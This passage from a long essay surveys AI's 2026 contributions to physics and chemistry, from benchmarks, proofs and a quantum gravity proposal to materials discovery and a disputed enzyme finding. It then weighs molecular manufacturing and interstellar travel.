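consultations. For T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 7 × 10³⁴, so nobody would use the method. The result matters because the number grows as a power of T and not exponentially. Peter Shor's code-breaking algorithm escapes the limit because its inputs have a repeating pattern.

David Turturean, who works at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, chose the problem and built the system that ran many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. He attributes the mathematical statements in the paper to AI. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford worked through the argument and explained it in a separate paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). Aaronson considers the proof correct but does not fully understand it, according to UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report, *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. *A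 short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) derives the conjecture by another route.

### Fifty unpublished problems

These successes could be a lucky selection, since people rarely announce the problems on which a model failed. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, avoided this by fixing the problems in advance. They collected 50 from working physicists, on subjects from fluids to black holes. A leading expert could typically solve one in a day or less. No answer was public, and each was a number or expression that nobody could easily guess. Five AI agents tried every problem once without hints, first with web access and then without it:

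| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without | Cost with web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list price |

Astra at first scored close to 90 per cent. The team checked its apparent mistakes and found subtle errors in several of the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, only one of Astra's answers was still wrong. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a score but not lower it, though a wrong answer from Astra is unlikely to match an expert's wrong answer by chance. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin wrote one of the faulty solutions. He now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it comments on almost all of them, according to unwire.hk's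 *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026).

The only problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. This is closer to what a theorist does with unexplained data than the other 49 problems are. But Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some wordplay, so the agents' failure is weak evidence of a general inability.

Chandra and colleagues call most of the problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies a known method to a new case. Physicists also have to invent theories and choose questions. In the team's experience, current agents have poor taste in problems and rarely switch to a more promising question when the original one proves too hard. In October, eight months after the gluon result, the team still knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an agent working on its own.

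Tests of whole research projects give much lower scores. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks that require an agent to read the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. The best of 26 set-ups passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27 per cent. According to a review of the attempts, the failures came more from loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition than from gaps in knowledge. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to work out what would follow if the assumptions of a published theory changed. Without outside sources, the models solved 19 to 74 per cent of the problems.

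Low scores can also come from bad tests. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes an audit in which physicists from Yale and elsewhere examined 250 answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. Only 12 had real physics errors. On one benchmark, a model's score rose from about 32 per cent to 94 per cent, though on a reduced set of problems and with four attempts at each. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but he is unsure about the earlier stage, when a physicist meets something confusing and builds a model to explain it.

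How much AI can help with missing data depends on that stage, and AI has begun to take part in measurements. In one Yale experiment, Claude controls laser pulses aimed at rubidium atoms and collects the results, and it can do a week of human work in a night. This helps where the equipment already exists and each measurement is quick, which is not the case for dark matter or quantum gravity.

### The Standard Model on a grid

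The Standard Model describes all the known elementary particles and every known force except gravity. Experiments have confirmed it extremely well, but nobody has a complete mathematical definition of it. Physicists usually calculate its predictions by adding small corrections, which fails when the forces are strong. For the strong nuclear force, they can instead replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, calculate on a computer, and see what happens as the spacing between the points shrinks.

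The weak nuclear force is hard to put on a grid because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. In the simplest grid version, a particle's momentum p enters the equations as sin(ap)/a, where a is the grid spacing. This is zero at p = 0, as it should be for a massless particle, but also at p = π/a. With two zeros in each of four dimensions, one particle becomes 2⁴ = 16. The standard way to remove the 15 extra particles mixes left-handed and right-handed particles together.

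*A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) claims to have overcome the problem. Martin Lüscher had solved it for a simpler class of forces in the late 1990s. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist from Santa Barbara visiting OpenAI, proposed extending Lüscher's method by comparing the grid with finer and finer ones, and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof. Craig calls the result a "candidate" definition of the Standard Model.

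The most important assessment so far is by Edward Witten, one of the leading theorists of the past half-century. In *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026), he credits Craig with solving the problem in enough generality to cover the Standard Model, and gives a simpler variant that a physicist named Hsu found independently. Witten adds that a computer could in principle carry out his version, but not with the usual Monte Carlo methods. These draw random samples in proportion to their weights, so the weights must be positive, and here they are not. The same obstacle has slowed work on the Hubbard model.

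According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Craig agrees that he has "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". He has yet to show that the theory behaves properly as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. In his blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, called the result a modest advance on Lüscher. He doubted that it would lead anywhere interesting, because earlier researchers had largely abandoned the approach as unpromising. Witten's paper, which appeared a few weeks later, is some evidence against his view. Both versions propose a firmer mathematical basis for a theory that experiments had already confirmed, but neither adds a new prediction.

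OpenAI has made a larger claim on less evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the October release refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis also included proofs that certain quantum theories with forces and matter exist in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the physics manuscripts to a group of outside experts, who released 1,147 pages about a month later. In another post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit rejects OpenAI's description of one of the theories as a completion of the Standard Model. The theory contains no Higgs field, which gives particles mass in the Standard Model. According to Woit, the experts have mainly checked that the Lean code matches the written claims, and their assessments of the theories with matter are still highly incomplete.

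### A candidate theory of quantum gravity

On 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, published a proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. He had worked on it with GPT-6 Astra for months and used about 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the scientist chooses the question and physical assumptions and judges the answers, while AI agents calculate, explore alternatives and review arguments.

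The theory describes a causal diamond, the region that light from one event can reach with time left to send a signal to a later event. Chandrasekaran first solves Einstein's equations on the surfaces along which the light travels. He then applies quantum rules to the quantities that remain free, and builds larger regions by joining diamonds.

As a check, he calculates the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons and gets a finite answer. The usual method, which expands in powers of G before adding up the contributions, gives infinity. A simple integral shows how this can happen. For any g > 0,

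∫₁^∞ dx / (x(1 + gx)) = ln((1 + g)/g)

which is finite. If someone expands the left side in powers of g first, the leading term is the integral of 1/x, which is infinite. The infinity comes from the order of the steps.

Chandrasekaran also recovers Einstein's equations approximately at low energies, as well as Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking's formula for the entropy of a black hole. This entropy measures how many microscopic states the black hole can have, and the formula sets it at a quarter of the black hole's surface area in Planck units. String theory and loop quantum gravity also reproduce the formula in some cases, so matching it does little to show which theory is right. Matching a small correction to the formula is a harder test. Ashoke Sen calculated the correction in 2012 and found that the existing result from loop quantum gravity seemed to disagree with his, whereas Chandrasekaran's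 result agrees with it. But nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, so the test compares one calculation with another.

Oppenheim was among the first experts to respond. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that he thinks the paper does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and leaves every serious problem unsolved. He also had Claude review the paper, and it listed more than ten problems. Oppenheim has a rival theory to defend, but other critics make specific objections. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) summarises a review which argues that Chandrasekaran assumes physical laws do not depend on the choice of coordinates, a basic symmetry of general relativity, without proving that a consistent quantum theory with that symmetry exists.

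Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out further gaps. The theory covers only space without matter. The argument that states exist inside a diamond depends on a step described in a footnote as heuristic, and the paper leads to no measurement that anyone could make today. The argument also has not been checked in Lean, unlike the year's best-known mathematical proofs.

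Woit dismissed the preprint as "worthless slop" in the comments on his blog, but did not identify an error. He argued that he had seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity fail, and that OpenAI has a record of misleading claims about physics. These are reasonable grounds for low expectations, but not evidence about this particular theory. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri took a more favourable view of the effort involved, telling readers that before AI the work would have taken years.

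An earlier case supports some of the suspicion. In December 2025 the journal *Physics Letters B* had just published a paper that built on an idea from GPT-5. Woit's post *Theoretical Physics Slop* quotes Oppenheim, who concluded that the idea was wrong and warned of papers that "pass peer review because they look technically correct". Checking a paper can also take far longer than writing it. Sky News Arabia describes an experiment in which ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic in high-energy physics and drafted a paper within hours, but people needed weeks to verify it.

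Chandrasekaran's proposal is therefore an incomplete candidate theory. Even if every calculation in it proves correct, it will still be awaiting a test, like string theory and loop quantum gravity. No AI system had produced a confirmed new theory of physics by early December 2026.

### Whether a final theory would be useful

A theory of everything might lead to very little new technology. The ratio (E/E_P)², where E is the energy of a process and E_P is the Planck energy, measures roughly how much quantum gravity matters to that process. It is about 10⁻⁵⁵ for a chemical bond, with an energy of a few electronvolts, and about 10⁻³⁹ for the fission of a uranium nucleus. Materials, medicines, computers and reactors would behave the same way whichever theory of quantum gravity were true.

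Earlier discoveries in electromagnetism led to radio, those in quantum mechanics to the transistor, and those in nuclear physics to the reactor. But all of them concerned energies that fairly small equipment could reach. More recent discoveries at higher energies have been less useful. No practical device uses the top quark, found in 1995, or the Higgs boson, found in 2012, although the accelerators and detectors built to find them have had other applications.

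Magnetic monopoles could be an exception. Some theories that unify the forces predict these heavy particles, which carry a single magnetic pole. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that certain monopoles could make protons decay without being used up themselves. An engine with a supply of them could turn most of the mass of ordinary matter into energy, whereas fusing hydrogen into helium converts only about 0.7 per cent. Nobody has found a monopole, and a final theory might show that none exist.

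For most purposes, physicists already know the laws they need. Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind most of physics and all of chemistry were known, but that they led to equations too complicated to solve. Better solutions could lead to quieter aircraft or explain high-temperature superconductors, and AI made more progress in solving such equations in 2026 than in any other part of physics. The company Physical Superintelligence hopes eventually to turn breakthroughs in theoretical physics into technology, but UA.News reports that it currently earns its revenue by modelling the heat, electricity, water and noise of data centres.

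## Unsolved problems in chemistry and atom-by-atom manufacturing

Physicists have known the laws behind every chemical bond and reaction for about a century, so chemistry isn't missing a fundamental theory, as physics is missing one of quantum gravity. Dirac claimed in 1929 that these laws were known, and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that the claim "looks better than ever". Wilczek expected computers to supplement and eventually replace laboratory experiments in chemistry, as they had already done in aircraft design. If that happens, a machine that could only think and calculate might still discover drugs and materials. How much it could discover would depend on how hard the known equations are to solve.

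### What an exact answer costs

For N electrons moving around fixed nuclei, quantum mechanics represents the total energy by the operator

H = −½ Σᵢ ∇ᵢ² + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ 1/|rᵢ − rⱼ| + Σᵢ V(rᵢ)

in units that remove the physical constants. The first sum is the energy of the electrons' motion, the second is their repulsion of one another, and the third is their attraction to the nuclei. The lowest energy that H allows, the ground-state energy, determines which shape a molecule settles into and whether a reaction releases energy.

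The repulsion between electrons makes the problem hard, because where one electron is likely to be depends on where all the others are. Preskill (2021), in *Quantum computing 40 years later*, points out that a complete description of a typical state of 300 two-level particles takes 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Each extra particle doubles the count of numbers needed. He adds that this range of states is partly an illusion, because particles that interact two at a time would need an exponentially long time to reach most of them. Ordinary molecules presumably never do.

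Dirac himself went on to call for approximate methods that would not need "too much computation". The most popular one, density functional theory, dates from the 1960s. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn showed that the ground-state energy depends only on the electron density ρ, which is a function of three coordinates however many electrons there are:

E₀ = min over ρ of { ∫ V(r)ρ(r) dr + F[ρ] }

The quantity F is the same for every molecule. Anyone who could compute it exactly and quickly could easily find the ground-state energy of any molecule. Chemists have invented hundreds of approximations to it.

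A fast and accurate method for computing F probably doesn't exist. *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Schuch and Verstraete, 2007) starts with a grid of quantum spins whose lowest energy is as hard to find as the solution to any problem in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. It converts the grid into a Hubbard model with a separate magnetic field at each site, then shows that real electrons would behave like this model in a suitably chosen potential. A fast way to compute F would therefore solve every problem in QMA quickly, which most experts think even quantum computers cannot do.

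The theorem is about the worst case, and it requires an error that shrinks as the number of electrons grows. The proof also encodes the hard problem entirely in the magnetic fields of a crystal, with a different field at every site, and chemists have no use for such a crystal. Schuch and Verstraete note that much lower accuracy is usually enough and that density functional theory works very well in practice. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete, 2013) proved that the problem stays NP-complete in the worst case even with an approximate potential, yet chemists run such calculations every day.

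In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) examined how the computation required grows for molecules that chemists care about. For alkanes, which are chains of carbon and hydrogen, the computation required by a good approximate method seemed to grow in proportion to the length of the chain, with a constant error per carbon atom. They found no evidence so far that quantum computers would be exponentially faster across chemistry as a whole. Preskill was a co-author, although a year earlier he had called simulating quantum systems the most promising use of quantum computers. The main exception is strongly correlated materials, such as the copper-oxide superconductors, which remain difficult.

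### A cluster of eight metal atoms

A useful approximation still has to be very accurate. The rate of a reaction with an energy barrier E is proportional to e^(−E/RT), where R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole, so an error of one kilocalorie per mole in the barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of five changes it by a factor of more than 4,000. Chemists therefore use "chemical accuracy" to mean an error of about one kilocalorie per mole.

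The FeMo-cofactor became a standard example of a molecule that might require a quantum computer to simulate. It is a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulphur atoms and a carbon atom inside nitrogenase, the enzyme some microbes use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Earlier calculations on a widely used model of the cluster had an error of about 63 kilocalories per mole.

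Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, reduced the uncertainty to about 1.25 with ordinary computers. They realised that the cluster has many competing states, each fairly simple. They listed 78,750 possible arrangements of the electrons, discarded most of them with quick calculations, and applied computationally demanding methods to the few that remained. Two different methods gave final energies about 0.6 kilocalories per mole apart. The largest part of the work took about 2.8 million processor-core hours. Zhai and colleagues estimate that the Frontier supercomputer, at its theoretical top speed, could do that part in under a minute, compared with 8.6 hours in a recent estimate for a future quantum computer.

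This is good evidence for the discovery premise, because researchers used a better idea to do what many people thought would take a new kind of machine. But most of the chemistry remains to be done. The final figure relies on extrapolations that have no formal theory behind them, and the model leaves out most of the protein. Zhai and colleagues call the ground-state energy "only the starting point" for understanding how the enzyme works.

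### How AlphaFold avoided the calculation

Sometimes a program can skip the equations. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. A computer that tested a trillion shapes a second would need about 10²⁸ years to test them all.

AlphaFold learned from measured structures instead of searching these shapes or calculating what the electrons do. It also uses evidence from evolution. When two distant parts of a chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a compensating mutation in the other. By comparing related proteins from many species, the program can infer which parts touch. In a blind test in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Google DeepMind has since released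 more than 200 million predicted structures, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

AlphaFold predicts the final shape of a protein but doesn't show how the protein folds into it. It is less reliable for proteins that switch between shapes, have no fixed shape, or have few known relatives. It also often misses the effect of a single mutation. A biologist who knows a protein's shape may not know what the protein does, and a drug that fits the protein may be toxic. Most branches of chemistry have no collection of measurements comparable to the one AlphaFold was trained on.

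### New materials, on paper and in the furnace

A crystal is stable only if no mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms has a lower energy. For a compound AB₂ whose only competitors are AB and pure B, the test is whether

E(AB₂) − [E(AB) + E(B)]

is negative. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a neural network trained on calculated energies of this kind, had found 2.2 million candidate crystals, about 380,000 of which it expected to be the most stable. Laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of the structures. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists in Santa Barbara, examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and some contained rare radioactive elements.

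The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to make such predicted materials. Its robots mixed powders, heated them, analysed the products with X-rays and chose what to try next. The same month GNoME was announced, the team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The predictions assumed that each metal in a crystal had its own fixed positions. In real crystals, two similar metals often share the same positions at random, which changes only a few weak peaks in the X-ray pattern. The team thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the samples more carefully,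 but defended the work as a demonstration that a laboratory could run itself.

The problem came up again in 2025, when Microsoft presented a crystal that its program MatterGen had designed to have a chosen stiffness. The measured stiffness was within about 20 per cent of the target, but the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt identified the crystal as a disordered compound first reported in 1972. To find new materials, a calculation therefore has to predict energies well and also allow for disorder, heat and the competing products that form in a furnace.

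Automated laboratories have done better when the aim was to improve something measurable. In 2025 a team at MIT described CRESt, a system combining language models with robots, which tested more than 900 mixtures as fuel-cell catalysts over three months. The best mixture contained eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. In the same year, chemical engineers at North Carolina State University collected at least ten times as much data from a self-driving laboratory by measuring reactions continuously instead of waiting for each one to finish.

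In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a remotely operated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. After about 36,000 different reactions, the cost of producing a test protein had fallen by 40 per cent. These gains came from tests that robots could repeat quickly in large numbers, and none of these projects discovered a new principle of chemistry.

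### The search for a room-temperature superconductor

A practical room-temperature superconductor would have to work at normal pressure too, and nobody has found one.

Compounds rich in hydrogen superconduct at much higher temperatures than the copper oxides, but only under enormous pressure. Theorists have usually predicted that these compounds would superconduct before experiments showed it. Calculations published in 2014 predicted that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur would superconduct at around 200 kelvin, and in 2015 physicists in Germany found that it did so at 203 kelvin. Lanthanum hydride was also predicted first, and experiments then found superconductivity at about 250 kelvin. In October 2025 a team led from Jilin University in China reported superconductivity at 298 kelvin, or 25 °C, in a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen that theorists had proposed the year before.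 The team squeezed the sample between the tips of two diamonds to about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure.

Theory works well here because these materials fit the 1957 explanation of superconductivity. In a theoretical study from 2025, Kostya Trachenko and colleagues estimated from the fundamental constants that the upper temperature limit for superconductivity by this mechanism is between 100 and 1,000 kelvin, so the laws of physics do not seem to rule out room-temperature superconductivity. In another theoretical study that year, Kun Gao and colleagues analysed more than 20,000 metals and concluded that a superconductor of this type was very unlikely to work at room temperature and normal pressure. A superintelligence might have to look for a different mechanism, perhaps the unexplained one in the copper oxides.

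Some apparent successes have not lasted. *Nature* retracted two papers by Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester that claimed room-temperature superconductivity, one in 2022 and one in 2023. In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducted above the boiling point of water. LK-99 was easy to make in a furnace, so other laboratories were able to show within a few weeks that the claim was wrong. They traced the sudden drop in its resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide, and found that pure crystals were insulators.

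### The enzyme system that Claude reported

In September 2026 Anthropic claimed in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its Claude agents had made a discovery in biochemistry "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein.

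The arrangement resembles CRISPR, and Anthropic's first experiments suggest that researchers might be able to program it similarly. Nobody yet knows what it does. Human scientists carried out all the experiments, and the preprint had not been peer-reviewed when the company announced it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase. Anthropic considered the surrounding system new, including the repeats and the second protein. Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks the company released.

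A few days later Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had drawn partly on his group's work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. Mestre said that the team had studied the system for four years without publishing its results, and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to records of that input.

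Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the Copenhagen material reached the model without seeing the training data. If none did, as Anthropic says, the agents found in less than a day something that specialists had known about but not published. If some did, the case is much weaker evidence of what Claude can discover. The agents did the part of the work that needs only existing data, and finding out what the system does will take further experiments.

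### Drexler's proposal

Molecular manufacturing is supposed to provide general control over matter, which better drugs, catalysts and superconductors would not, valuable as they would be. That is why so much of Bostrom's 2003 list depends on it. In a 1959 talk that Preskill quotes, Richard Feynman said that he saw nothing in the principles of physics against arranging things atom by atom. Eric Drexler turned this idea into a detailed proposal in a 1981 paper, in *Engines of Creation*, and in the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992).

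In an ordinary flask, molecules collide at random and react wherever they are most reactive. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, which would use tiny conveyors and arms to carry each reactive molecule to a chosen place, so that its position would determine where the reaction happened. Other machines would join the resulting parts into larger and larger ones, inside a desktop "nanofactory" that could also build more nanofactories.

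He expected each arm to carry out around a million reactions a second. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ carbon atoms, so one arm adding an atom at a time would take about 1.6 trillion years to build it. To finish in an hour, a factory would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms. Nobody could build that many one by one, so the proposal depends heavily on machines that can make more machines. If each set of arms could make another, one arm would become more than 10¹⁶ after 54 doublings.

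### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, thought such machines were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which he and Drexler argued about this.

Smalley had made his first objection, "fat fingers", in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that to control a reaction, a machine would have to control every atom near the forming bond. Each atom would need its own manipulator, and the manipulators, also made of atoms, would not all fit. Drexler replied that his machines would position whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and that he had never proposed holding atoms one at a time. In a molecule, bonds between neighbouring atoms hold them in place.

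The "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would bond to the manipulator and not come off. Drexler again answered that his design had no such fingers. A working tool would still have to release its cargo, so the cargo must bond more strongly to the product than to the tool. Whether it does depends on the particular molecules, and chemists can calculate it. Stickiness therefore limits the choice of tools, but it does not prove that no tool could work.

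Smalley then changed his argument to say that if the machines worked like enzymes, they would need water and could not make anything that is unstable in water. Living things cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon, for example. His claim about enzymes was too strong, since chemists had shown by the 1980s that some of them work in organic solvents with almost no water. Drexler's main reply was that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make diamond and semiconductors from hot gases, and he wanted to add control over position to similar reactions. Groups of atoms fixed near the reaction site could do some of what water does in a cell.

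In his last and best objection, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". All the nearby atoms move at once during a reaction, and an arm controls only a few of those movements. Drexler had said that designers could choose different molecules or conditions whenever a reaction went wrong. Smalley answered that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be very short.

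In 2008 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle published calculations suggesting that nine molecular tools could build diamond and one another through 65 reaction sequences. The calculations used density functional theory and took about 100,000 hours of processor time. They are some evidence against Smalley's view, and a superintelligence could extend such calculations much further. But the 2008 calculations cover a small family of carbon structures, and no laboratory has carried out the full set of reactions.

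### The 2006 review and what came after

A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the subject in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). Self-assembly, in which molecules come together without outside guidance, was already good enough for making many materials and simple devices. It has no way to correct mistakes, however. If each of n parts goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of a perfect product is

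(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn)

With one error per million parts, a product with a million parts comes out perfect 37 per cent of the time, and one with ten million parts does so about once in 22,000 attempts. Complex products therefore need a method of sorting or repair, which living cells have.

The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter at the scale of atoms. Researchers had already removed single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and used the gaps to place single phosphorus atoms. But the committee described a "vast gulf" between these slow experiments and mass production. It calculated that if the smallest features that factories could make kept halving in size every five years, industry would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, around 2046. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of Drexler's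 factories, and it recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

Researchers have since made progress. In 2012 a team in Sydney built a transistor whose working part was one phosphorus atom, placed with a scanning tunnelling microscope. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecular machine that travels along a track, picks up three amino acids and joins them in order. It works in solution and takes many hours to do what a ribosome does in less than a second. In 2017 the group described a molecular arm that moves a molecule between two reaction sites and can make any of four products, depending on the order of the chemical signals it receives. Other groups have folded DNA into movable arms and designed proteins that do not exist in nature.

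Most of this work resembles biology more than Drexler's miniature factory. The machines are flexible, sit in liquid and depend on random thermal motion, which would be a nuisance in a rigid machine. Cells show that some kind of molecular manufacturing is possible, since their molecular machines build complicated things, including copies of themselves, but not that a dry factory could make almost any stable object at a million steps a second. Drexler wrote in 2003 that reaching such a factory would take several generations of simpler machines, each helping to build the next. A superintelligence could design every generation in advance, but it would still have to build and test each one before using it to make the next.

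## Interstellar travel

Two working spacecraft have reached interstellar space. Voyager 1 is leaving the Sun at about 17 kilometres a second, and at that speed it would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Interstellar travel is therefore physically possible, but current spacecraft are far too slow to reach another star within a human lifetime. People who expect a superintelligence to reach the stars expect it to use much faster ships.

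### Distance and energy

Proxima Centauri is 4.25 light years away and has two confirmed planets, according to Explaining Science's *Breakthrough Starshot* (2026). The trip takes 8.5 years at half the speed of light, 21 years at a fifth and about 42 years at a tenth. A radio signal from the probe takes another 4.25 years to reach Earth, so even a probe travelling at almost the speed of light could not return a picture within 8.5 years of its launch.

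Passengers would have a shorter wait than people on Earth, because clocks on a moving ship run slow by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²). At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the trip would last 4.3 years for people on Earth and about seven months for those on board. An uploaded mind could pause until it arrived, though neither this nor time dilation would shorten the wait for people on Earth.

The kinetic energy of a ship of mass m at speed v is

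E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At a tenth of the speed of light, a ship's kinetic energy is about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram. A 1,000-tonne ship, a little over twice the mass of the International Space Station, would need 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, or about nine months of the world's present energy use. At half the speed of light, it would need 31 times as much. These figures assume an engine that wastes no energy and a ship that never slows down. The Sun gives off 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules in about a millionth of a second, which is why the most ambitious proposals begin by collecting sunlight on a huge scale.

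### Rockets, fusion and sails

A rocket has to carry its fuel, and most of the fuel goes on accelerating the rest of the fuel. If the exhaust leaves at speed vₑ, and the rocket's mass falls from m₀ to m₁ as it burns, its speed changes by

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

The required mass ratio m₀/m₁ is therefore e^(Δv/vₑ). The best chemical engines have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second. A rocket with such an engine would need a mass ratio with about 2,900 digits to reach a tenth of the speed of light, or 30,000 kilometres a second. An electric engine with exhaust ten times as fast would still need a ratio with about 290 digits. *Project Setu* (2026), a design study for a spacecraft driven by light, calls this an "insurmountable barrier" for both kinds of engine.

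Nuclear fusion would give a much faster exhaust, though nobody has built a fusion rocket. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that an ideal one could reach an exhaust speed of about 8.4 per cent of the speed of light. Reaching a tenth of light speed would then take a mass ratio of only 3.3, or about 11 if the ship also has to stop. In the 1970s the British Interplanetary Society designed a fusion ship, Daedalus, that would have weighed 54,000 tonnes at launch, 50,000 of them fuel.

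A sail avoids the problem by leaving the engine and its energy supply behind. When a perfect mirror reflects a laser beam of power P, the light pushes it with a force of 2P/c. A 100-gigawatt beam therefore exerts about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult, which would accelerate an object of a few grams enormously but barely affect a large ship. To push 1,000 tonnes at a hundredth of Earth's gravity, the laser would need about 15 terawatts, not much less than all the power people now use. It would have to run for almost ten years to bring the ship to a tenth of the speed of light.

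### Breakthrough Starshot

In April 2016 the technology investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send very small sails to the Alpha Centauri system, which includes Proxima, and pledged $100 million towards a proof of concept. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes a sail about four metres wide that would weigh about a gram and carry a tiny spacecraft. A rocket would take it into space, and lasers on the ground would then push it with 100 gigawatts for ten minutes, accelerating it to a fifth of the speed of light. It would fly past Proxima about two decades later.

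The project is now on hold. Its director, Pete Worden, told the magazine that his team was trying to pass parts of it on to others. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose plan had persuaded Milner, said that "there was no $100 million", and that his group received less than $200,000 over eight years. James Benford, who led the sail team for several years, defends the project in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026). He writes that Starshot paused in 2024 but was never cancelled, and that its first phase, which was meant only to look for fatal flaws, found none. He estimates that this phase cost $25 million and calls the magazine's figure of $4.5 million absurd. Nobody has yet decided whether to begin the second phase, which would test the ideas in laboratories and in orbit.

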